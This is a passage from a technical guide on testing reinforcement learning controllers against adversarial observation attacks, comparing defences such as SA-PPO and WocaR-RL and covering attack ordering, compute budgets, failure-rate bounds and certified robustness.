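In tests by Sun and colleagues, SA-PPO scored higher than ATLA-PPO on the walker under Robust Sarsa (3,808 to 3,239), but lower under SA-RL (2,908 to 3,663) and PA-AD (1,042 to 1,224). The Robust Sarsa and SA-RL gaps are each about four times their standard error over the test episodes, so chance variation between episodes doesn't explain the reversal. The PA-AD gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

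ATLA-PPO was trained against SA-RL adversaries, which may be why it did well under SA-RL. Training against one attack doesn't necessarily protect a controller against others. On Hopper, the controller trained against PA-AD kept 73% of its return under PA-AD but only 44% under SA-RL. Testing a controller only with the attack used in its training can therefore overstate its robustness, even if that attack is usually the strongest.

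A tie between two controllers can also be misleading. On Ant, ATLA-PPO and PA-ATLA-PPO had almost equal returns under both Robust Sarsa and SA-RL, but their returns differed by 2,766 under PA-AD.

Li and colleagues found that a different defence had the highest return on Hopper under each of the three learned attacks. SA-PPO was best under Robust Sarsa, with a return of 1,407. Their own method, BAR-PPO, which trains against adversaries weaker than the worst case, was best under SA-RL (1,728). Liang and colleagues' WocaR-PPO was best under PA-AD (2,124).

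### A test with 2,328 attackers per controller

Such reversals may have occurred because the testers trained too few attackers to find the strongest version of each attack. Andam and colleagues trained far more in tests they reported in September 2026, which covered eight training methods on three robots. They used 2,328 attackers for every pair of method and robot: 1,296 for PA-AD, 600 for SA-RL and 432 for Robust Sarsa. Their search ranges give 776 settings, each apparently trained from three random starts. They cite earlier studies that used 30, 50 or 216 attackers.

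The eight methods build on three defences:

- SA is the penalty used in SA-PPO.
- Radial is the defence described above.
- WocaR-RL trains a second critic to estimate the return under a worst-case attack, and steers the controller towards actions with high estimates.

Two methods add the SA penalty to Radial and WocaR-RL. During training, the three "RaC" methods raise the weight of the robustness term while the controller breaks a robustness limit and lower it otherwise. RaC-Mono is the version related to WocaR-RL. The table gives each method's clean return and its lowest return under any of the three attack types.

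| Training | HalfCheetah, clean | HalfCheetah, worst | Hopper, clean | Hopper, worst | Walker, clean | Walker, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL alone | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 | 4,397 | 3,147 | 1,151 | 4,800 | 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 | 4,670 | 2,782 | 1,157 | 4,434 | 1,603 |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| Radial + SA | 5,272 | 4,614 | 2,877 | 1,054 | 4,588 | 3,977 |
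| RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 3,728 | 2,617 | 1,487 | 5,585 | 4,644 |
| SA | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 | 2,276 | 1,074 | 5,763 | 3,866 |

Clean return was a poor predictor of robustness. On the walker, the two controllers with the highest clean returns had the lowest returns under attack.

Even with this many attackers, rankings reversed from one attack to another. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial beat Radial under Robust Sarsa, by 4,681 to 4,028, and under PA-AD, by 4,510 to 4,033, but lost under SA-RL, by 3,728 to 4,037. In a test with Robust Sarsa alone, the adjustable weight would have appeared to raise the return by 653, whereas comparing each controller's lowest return across the attacks shows a loss of 300. RaC-Radial's returns under SA-RL varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,195.

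The way Andam and colleagues selected controllers may have contributed to this reversal. For each method, they searched over training settings, kept the controllers with high clean returns, and discarded those that did poorly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers. They then ran the full set of attacks on the rest and reported the controller that did best. Screening with Robust Sarsa removes controllers that are weak against that attack, but it can miss weaknesses that only SA-RL exploits. The table also compares the best controller found with each method, so an ordinary training run may do worse.

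The averaging also hides some failures. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the returns. If a robot falls in 20% of episodes and runs well in the rest, this mean excludes every fall. "Worst" in the table therefore means the most damaging attack, not the worst episodes under it.

### Different versions of WocaR-RL

The drop from 5,666 to −89 shouldn't count against WocaR-RL as published. The full method also penalises the controller for changing its action under a perturbation, most heavily in states where a bad action does the most harm. The version that scored −89 lacks this penalty. Liang and colleagues explain that the penalty matters because an attacker has more bad actions to choose from if a small perturbation can cause very different actions. Adding the SA penalty, which is similar but weights all states equally, raised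 the worst HalfCheetah return to 4,397.

Liang and colleagues reported that the full method was often the most robust under four attacks, including PA-AD. On the walker, its return under the strongest attack was 20% higher than that of PA-ATLA-PPO. They also reported that it beat the ATLA methods on Hopper even without the penalty. In the 2026 study, the version without the penalty was the least robust of the eight on Hopper. This fits poorly with the earlier result, although the 2026 study didn't include the ATLA methods.

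Li and colleagues tested the version with the penalty, using the official code. Its lowest return across their attacks was 2,270 on HalfCheetah and 1,064 on the walker, compared with the 4,397 and 4,444 that Andam and colleagues obtained with the SA penalty. Part of the difference is probably because Li and colleagues reported the median of 17 training runs, while Andam and colleagues reported the best controller from a search. The training algorithm also matters. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) found WocaR-RL's techniques hard to transfer to an algorithm that learns from stored experience. Results from different studies therefore can't be compared by method name alone.

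### A ranking that held

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a more stable ranking. Four agents share one controller and must reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid within 64 steps. Each receives a 5 × 5 view of nearby obstacles and other agents, plus a hint towards its goal. The tests used five families of attack on these views: FGSM, PGD, Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and dropout of whole channels. Varying the attack strengths gave 21 settings, each with 30 episodes.

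Adv-PPO trains the controller on FGSM or PGD perturbations and penalises it for changing its actions under small perturbations. Adv-PPO+MACER then fine-tunes that controller to keep the same action under random noise. Post-hoc MACER applies the noise training afterwards to recorded behaviour. The table gives the percentage of agents that reached their goals.

| Controller | No attack | Mean of 21 settings | Worst setting |
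|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |
| Post-hoc MACER | 59.2% | 65.0% | 8.3% |

Adv-PPO+MACER came first, Adv-PPO second and standard PPO third on both the mean and the worst setting. The order was the same under a stronger PGD test, which took the lowest success rate over five random starts. Training against gradient attacks therefore also worked against kinds of noise that weren't used in that training. The study is small and includes no learned adversary, so it doesn't show whether the ranking would be the same against an attacker that plans ahead.

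The controllers' scores changed much more between attacks than their ranking did. Ahmed attributes standard PPO's 2.5% to FGSM at ε = 0.20, but it scored 72.5% in the five-start PGD test at the same ε, possibly because PGD's random starts made its errors partly cancel from step to step, as with MaxDiff on the cart. A tester who had run only PGD would have ranked these three controllers correctly but greatly underestimated how fragile the standard one was.

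### When attacks should agree

Within one threat model, each controller has a single worst-case return W. An imperfect attack leaves the controller with W + s, where s is the attack's shortfall. Apart from sampling error, the measured gap between controllers A and B is

(W_A − W_B) + (s_A − s_B)

Suppose controllers A and B have worst-case returns of 2,000 and 1,500. If an attack misses the worst case by 300 on A and by 1,000 on B, the measured returns are 2,300 and 2,500, and B wrongly ranks first. The ranking is reliable if the true gap is large or the attack misses by similar amounts on both controllers. In the 2026 study, WocaR-RL without the penalty was far behind and came last under every attack on every robot. On HalfCheetah and the walker, the winner depended on the attack, and the leading returns were close under at least one attack.

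Shortfalls tend to differ when one controller has trained against the attack, or when gradient masking affects only one of them. They can also differ when the attacker has had too little training to find a defended controller's weaknesses.

If the attacks use different channels, the controllers' ranking can reverse without either ranking being wrong, because a controller's worst-case return depends on the channel. In the drone tests described earlier, an undefended controller did better under constant satellite spoofing than controllers trained against perturbed observations. Even perfect attacks could produce such a result.

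Controller rankings at similar budgets on the same channel usually agree, since a slightly larger ε seldom changes the worst case much. They can differ when a controller's performance collapses just beyond a certain budget, as with the defended Pong controller in the section on iterative gradient attacks.

### Worst across attacks or an average

Within one threat model, a controller's lowest return across attacks is a better summary than its average. Each attack gives an upper bound on the same worst-case return, so the lowest bound is the closest to it. A tester could raise any controller's average by adding mild attacks, but this wouldn't change its lowest return. Sun and colleagues averaged returns over five conditions, including random noise. On the walker, this put SA-PPO ahead of ATLA-PPO by 3,259 to 3,178. Without the random noise, ATLA-PPO leads by 2,990 to 2,857.

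The worst result across attacks has its own weaknesses. It depends on how hard the tester searched, so a controller that faced 2,000 attackers will tend to look worse than one that faced 20. It also rests on a single measurement, which may be imprecise. In the worst setting of the path-finding test, post-hoc MACER beat standard PPO by 8.3% to 2.5%, but that is only 10 agents out of 120 against 3. Without an attack, MACER was 37 percentage points behind, so few engineers would choose it.

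Comparing controllers only by their worst return also ignores results that can help choose between two with similar minimums. On Ant, Li and colleagues measured a worst return of 2,355 for SA-PPO and 2,364 for Radial, but SA-PPO did better without an attack and under five of the six attacks. That is a good reason to prefer SA-PPO unless PA-AD is the main concern.

A poor controller can look good when results are reported as the share of clean return it keeps under attack. Li and colleagues also trained an Ant controller directly against a worst-case adversary. It kept 96% of its clean return, but its return under attack was only 1,648, down from 1,709, which is well below SA-PPO's worst return.

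A threat-weighted score weights each condition's return by how often the condition occurs. This makes sense for faults with known frequencies, such as a sensor that drops out in 2% of episodes. Suppose the only conditions on HalfCheetah are normal operation and an attack in a share q of episodes. With the 2026 figures, WocaR-RL alone has an expected return of 5,666 − 5,755q, and RaC-SA has 4,983 − 181q. WocaR-RL alone, the more fragile controller, has the higher expected return as long as q is below about 12%.

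That tradeoff may be acceptable for a rare accidental fault, provided the reward accounts for all the harm a failure would do. It isn't acceptable under deliberate attack, because an attacker who discovers the weakness can use it in every episode. q is then no longer a fixed property of the environment, and the relevant return is −89.

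## Assembling, running and reporting a set of attacks

Before running any attacks, the tester writes down the threat model and the pass criteria, fixes the controller's weights and measures its performance without an attack. Running each attack on a fragile controller, such as an undefended one for the same task, helps to check that the attack works. The tester should start with the attacks that need the least computation, because if one makes the controller fail, those that need more may be unnecessary.

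### The order of attacks

| Step | What to run | Result that calls for a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Noise floor | Uniform noise, full-size errors with random signs, a constant offset | Any pass, because noise is such a weak attack |
| 2. FGSM | One gradient step at several budgets | FGSM does less damage than noise |
| 3. Tuned PGD | MaxDiff and a critic objective, each with several random starts | PGD does less damage than FGSM, or extra steps still lower the return |
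| 4. Gradient-free check | Random search, or perturbations from a surrogate | It does more damage than PGD, which suggests gradient masking |
| 5. Learned adversary | Several attackers with different settings and starting weights | It does less damage than PGD, or can't break the reference controller |
| 6. Structured attacks | Spoofing, patches, pushes or other agents, as the threat model requires | The worst result lies inside the tested range, but neighbouring settings differ sharply |

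A failure at any step is enough to reject the controller if it recurs on fresh episodes and the budget leaves the task solvable. Passing a step never justifies skipping later ones, and step 6 matters even after five passes because it uses different channels. To compare two controllers, the tester has to run every step on both with equal effort, even if one fails early.

If the controller passes at every step, the tester can check whether more effort would change the result. Suppose 20 learned adversaries lower the return to 3,100 and 20 more lower it to 3,080, with a standard error of 50. Training more of the same kind probably won't change the result. If the second 20 instead lower the return to 2,600, the search isn't finished.

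PGD needs two objectives because the strongest one varies from task to task. Tuning PGD on recorded observations takes little computation. The tester can try several step sizes on 1,000 observations, keep the two or three settings that reach the highest loss, and run only those over whole episodes. Keeping more than one is sensible because the setting with the highest loss may not give the lowest return.

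### Minimum sets for three controllers

| | Low-dimensional state | Camera-driven | Shares its space with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Walking robot, voltage regulator | Robot arm that picks up objects | Car in traffic |
| Noise floor | Random signs, constant offset | Changes in brightness, blur and viewpoint | Random but lawful behaviour by the others |
| Gradient attacks | FGSM; PGD with MaxDiff and Robust Sarsa | The same on pixels, if the attacker can alter image data | The same on the measured positions of the others |
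| Gradient-free check | Random search over the readings | Perturbations from a surrogate | Search over the others' starting positions and speeds |
| Learned adversary | SA-RL, with some PA-AD attackers | PA-AD or a deceptive policy | An opponent trained within ordinary physical limits |
| Structured attacks | Drift, frozen readings, delay, pushes | An optimised patch and an ordinary patch in the same place | Sudden braking and cutting in, with a check that the crash was avoidable |

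Camera-driven controllers need a different learned adversary because SA-RL did little damage on Atari images. A controller can belong to more than one column. For example, a delivery robot that steers by camera among pedestrians needs both the second and third sets of attacks.

### What the attacks cost

The search by Andam and colleagues in September 2026 gives a realistic estimate of the computation a thorough test needs. Each combination of training method and robot took about 1,382 CPU-hours, or roughly 22 hours on a 64-core machine. Testing eight methods on three robots took about 33,000 CPU-hours, not counting training the controllers or running the preliminary attacks used to select them.

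| Attack | Attackers | CPU-hours | CPU-hours per attacker | Gave the lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 432 | 172 | 0.40 | 13 of 24 cases |
| SA-RL | 600 | 275 | 0.46 | 8 of 24 cases |
| PA-AD | 1,296 | 935 | 0.72 | 3 of 24 cases |

Someone with a smaller compute budget should train Robust Sarsa critics first and then SA-RL attackers. Together these took 447 CPU-hours, a third of the total, and found the same lowest return as the whole search in 21 of 24 cases. In two more cases they came within about 200 points. The one large miss was on a walker controller, whose return was 2,667 under Robust Sarsa but 1,603 under PA-AD. Robust Sarsa alone took an eighth of the computation, but overstated the lowest return by more than 400 points in five cases.

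A few PA-AD attackers are still worth including, since PA-AD was the strongest attack in 11 of 12 cases in the 2021 tests by Sun and colleagues. At the rates in the table, 40 Robust Sarsa critics, 20 SA-RL attackers and 20 PA-AD attackers would take about 40 CPU-hours. Andam and colleagues report only the strongest attacker of each kind, so it is unknown how much damage such a small search would miss.

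Their search ranges are a useful starting point. For Robust Sarsa, they varied the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.005 and the weight of the smoothness penalty from 0 to 1. They trained the SA-RL and PA-AD attackers for 2 million steps each. If compute is limited, drawing settings at random from these ranges is better than trying every learning rate with a single penalty weight. The compute requirements are for small networks with two layers of 64 units, and a slow simulator or camera input would raise them.

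Evaluation also takes time. Andam and colleagues ran each attack for 1,000 episodes. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is a million steps, half as many as it takes to train an SA-RL attacker. A tester can avoid most of these steps by running every attack for 50 episodes, then running long evaluations of only the strongest few.

### Seeds, averages and the strongest attacker

The number of training runs to test depends on the claim. If a company will deploy one controller, the test needs many episodes with that controller. Testing a claim about a training method requires several controllers trained from different random starts. For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 controllers for each method and robot. In another comparison, they trained 11 and reported the one with the median return under the strongest attack. In the benchmark of their RoAd-RL library, Mohan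 and colleagues ran 115,200 episodes, but apparently trained only one controller for each algorithm and task. The benchmark's three random seeds therefore measure variation between episodes, and another training run might give a different ranking.

The interquartile mean works well for comparing typical performance, but it can hide accidents because it excludes the lowest quarter of returns. A safety report should therefore also include the number of crashes or the average return of the worst 5% of episodes, called the conditional value at risk.

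The bias from reporting the lowest average, described earlier for 200 adversaries, grows with the number of attackers. If 2,328 equally strong attackers each run for 50 episodes, with a standard deviation of 500 points, the lowest average will typically be about 3.5 standard errors, or 250 points, below the true value. A controller that faced more attackers would look worse even if the extra attackers were no stronger. With 1,000 episodes each, as in the actual search, the bias would be about 55 points.

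Rerunning the chosen attacker on fresh episodes removes this bias. If the tester reruns the five strongest attackers and again reports the lowest result, a small bias remains, which would be at most about 26 points with 500 fresh episodes per attacker.

Failures need a different calculation. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose an acceptance test for controllers that a supplier delivers without revealing their weights. An episode counts as a failure if the controller misses its goal or exceeds its safety limit. Counting both prevents a controller from looking safe because its episodes end early. After k failures in N independent episodes, the Clopper-Pearson method gives an upper limit on the true failure rate:

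upper limit = the (1 − δ) quantile of the Beta(k + 1, N − k) distribution

With δ = 0.05, the method produces a limit at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. Zero failures in 59 episodes give a limit of 5%, and zero in 299 give 1%. GS and colleagues accept a controller if this limit is below a chosen threshold.

For average returns, they use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that returns stay within a known range from a to b. The true average is then at least

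measured average − (b − a) √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

again with confidence 1 − δ. If returns lie between 0 and 1,000, 300 episodes give a lower limit about 71 points below the measured average.

GS and colleagues call their results certificates and apply them to a grid of sensor and actuator noise levels. Each certificate covers the average over random noise, not the worst case. The same formulas work for episodes under a trained attacker, but they then bound the failure rate only for that attacker.

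### A test plan for a drone

This plan is for a learned controller that flies a drone 20 m along a straight path and holds it over a target. The plan's figures are all invented. The controller acts 50 times a second on 12 readings, three each for position, velocity, orientation and turning rate. A flight lasts 30 seconds and fails if the drone strays more than 3 m from its path, tilts by more than 45°, touches the ground or ends more than 2 m from the target.

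| Channel | Budget | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Position readings | 0.5 m per axis | Steps 1 to 5, on all 12 readings together |
| Velocity readings | 0.2 m/s per axis | As above |
| Orientation readings | 2° in roll and pitch, 5° in heading | As above |
| Turning-rate readings | 3° per second | As above |
| Satellite receiver | 1.5 m sideways | Constant offset and drift of 0.1 m/s, in eight directions |
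| Position data | Delay of up to 0.2 s, or a one-second freeze | Five delays; freezes at ten moments |
| Motors | 5% of full thrust each | Action attack with an attack-aware critic |
| Wind | Gusts of up to 6 m/s | Learned adversary |

In a real plan, these limits would come from sensor logs, motor tests and weather records, and would then be converted to the network's units as described earlier. Because the limits differ, FGSM moves each reading by its own limit, and PGD's step size is a fixed share of that limit. The first five steps edit the network's inputs directly, while the satellite offset is added at the simulated receiver.

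The drone may finish as far as 2 m from its target because no controller could correct a constant 1.5 m offset in the satellite position readings without a second position sensor.

Each candidate attacker gets 50 flights, and the strongest of each kind gets 300 new flights. The controller passes if the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is below 2% under every attack. This allows at most one failure in each set of 300 flights, since one failure gives an upper limit of 1.6% and two give 2.1%.

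Good controllers often fail a test with so few flights. One with a true failure rate of 0.5% would fail 44% of the time. With 1,000 flights, the same criterion allows 12 failures, and that controller would almost always pass.

Testing many attacks doesn't require a stricter limit for each, because the controller has to pass them all. If its failure rate under one attack is above 2%, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that attack, and so at most a 5% chance of passing the whole test. The tester needs a correction only if the report claims that all the upper limits hold at once. For ten attacks, the tester would use δ = 0.005 for each, and 300 flights without a failure would give a limit of 1.8% instead of 1%.

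The results section might look like this, again with invented figures. The third column gives the drone's largest distance from its path in each flight, averaged over 300 flights.

| Attack | Search effort | Largest distance | Failures in 300 | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.3 m | 0 | 1.0% | Pass |
| Random signs | Strongest of 3 noise types | 0.4 m | 0 | 1.0% | Pass |
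| FGSM | 1 gradient per observation | 0.6 m | 0 | 1.0% | Pass |
| PGD, MaxDiff | 20 steps, 5 starts | 0.7 m | 0 | 1.0% | Pass |
| PGD, Robust Sarsa | 40 critics | 1.1 m | 1 | 1.6% | Pass |
| Random search | 500 queries per observation | 0.9 m | 0 | 1.0% | Pass |
| SA-RL | 40 attackers | 1.9 m | 17 | 8.4% | Fail |
| Satellite offset or drift | 16 settings | 1.8 m | 0 | 1.0% | Pass |
| Delay or freeze | 15 settings | 0.8 m | 0 | 1.0% | Pass |
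| Motor errors | 20 critics | 0.9 m | 0 | 1.0% | Pass |
| Gusts | 20 attackers | 1.3 m | 1 | 1.6% | Pass |

The written verdict could read: "The controller fails because false readings within the stated limits made the drone leave its path in 17 of 300 flights. The attacker varied the velocity error in time with the drone's sideways swing. At half the limits, the strongest of 40 newly trained attackers caused no failures in 300 flights. The same method made an undefended controller fail in 291 of 300 flights."

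The tester could have stopped after SA-RL, but the engineers learned from the remaining attacks that the observation channel needs work first. The next test could limit how fast the errors change, since real velocity errors may not change that quickly. The report should also give the random seeds, attack settings and simulator version so that someone else can repeat the test.

### Available software

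No single library covers all six steps. RoAd-RL, released in June 2026, works with controllers trained in Stable-Baselines3, a popular reinforcement learning library. Its first release includes FGSM, PGD and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack. Mohan and colleagues leave black-box attacks and certified bounds to later versions. Users can add their own attacks, and a trained SA-RL network should fit easily because the library gives each attack the current observation, the budget and the controller. Satellite spoofing requires changes to the simulator.

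RoAd-RL's main score, the area under the curve of return against ε divided by the area without an attack, can hide a complete failure at the largest budget. For example, a controller that keeps its full return up to ε = 0.025 and has none at 0.05 scores 0.75 if the curve is drawn with straight lines between the tested budgets. Reporting the return at each ε avoids this problem.

The library also includes seven defences that process the observations before they reach the controller, but some do more harm than the attacks. On LunarLander, the DQN controller kept 0.793 of its clean score under FGSM without a defence, but 0.547 when its observations were rounded to 4 bits. Averaging the last three observations helped the continuous-action controller, raising its score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. But the library computes the attack on the controller alone and applies the defence afterwards,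 so an attack that accounts for the averaging might remove much of this gain.

A tester can adapt the image-classifier attacks in Foolbox and CleverHans to controllers with discrete actions. Zhang and colleagues published their code and trained controllers, some of which could serve as fragile controllers for comparison. Robust Gymnasium, the benchmark by Gu and colleagues, is a better starting point for disturbances to actions and dynamics.

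### Certified bounds

A certified bound complements the attacks by proving that no attack in a stated set can do more than a certain amount of damage.

Interval bounds give the range of every number in the network, computed layer by layer from the range of every reading. If the preferred action's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other action, no perturbation in the set can change the action. Fischer and colleagues trained game controllers with these bounds and certified actions against changes of one grey level in every pixel.

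The ranges are always valid but can be much too wide. Suppose a network computes h₁ = x + 1 and h₂ = x, then outputs h₁ − h₂, which is always 1. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, interval bounds put h₁ between 1.4 and 1.6, h₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output between 0.8 and 1.2. The output range is too wide because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on the same x. Convex relaxation accounts for this dependence by enclosing each part of the network between simple functions of the input, and here it gives exactly 1. It takes more computation but usually gives tighter bounds. Both Zhang and colleagues and Andam and colleagues used auto_LiRPA, a library that computes such bounds automatically.

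With a budget of 1/255, Zhang and colleagues certified every action of their most robust controller in Pong, 98% in BankHeist and 48% in RoadRunner. In Pong this also guarantees the return, because an attacked game runs the same as a clean one. A missing certificate doesn't show that a controller is fragile, since another Pong controller kept a perfect score under PGD although they could certify none of its actions.

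For continuous actions, these methods limit how far an action can move, but we can infer little about the return from that limit. The theorem in the first section links the two, but it is too loose for long tasks. Andam and colleagues found a small error in its constant. When γ = 0.99, the constant should be 20,000 times the largest reward instead of about 19,800 times. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a certified return was impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks.

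Randomised smoothing gets around this by changing the controller. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. Suppose the noisy controller reaches a return of at least R in a share p of episodes. Under any attack whose perturbations over the whole episode have a combined l2 length of at most B, it still does so in a share of at least

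Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.99 and B = σ = 0.2, the guaranteed share is 91%. In practice, p is itself a lower confidence limit from sampled episodes. Repeating the calculation for many values of R gives a bound on the average return.

Later methods certify other quantities. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds a lower bound on the average return directly by optimisation, without going through thresholds. *CROP* offers bounds on the average return, on a chosen percentile and on the return of a single episode. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* certifies a score that also penalises variable returns:

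(1/β) log E[exp(β × return)], with β < 0

For small β, this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance. If the average return is 1,000, the standard deviation is 100 and β is −0.01, the score is about 950. Training a controller to avoid risk generally raised its certified bound, especially at large budgets, but too much risk aversion lowered it again.

A smoothing certificate can cover much smaller perturbations than its B suggests, because B limits the total perturbation over the whole episode. The drone takes 12 readings at each of 1,500 steps per flight, so an attacker who spreads B = 0.2 evenly can change each reading by only 0.2/√18,000 ≈ 0.0015. If the position reading has a standard deviation of 4 m, that is 6 mm, compared with the 0.5 m in the test plan. To get this guarantee, the drone would have to fly with random position errors of typically 0.8 m. The certificate would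 still not cover a patch, a gust or a large satellite offset.

Smoothing can also lower performance too much to be usable. When Ahmed smoothed the path-finding controllers with σ = 0.10, only about 65% of agents reached their goals even with no attack, compared with about 95% for the best unsmoothed controllers. Ahmed therefore recommends deploying the unsmoothed controller, which the certificate does not cover.
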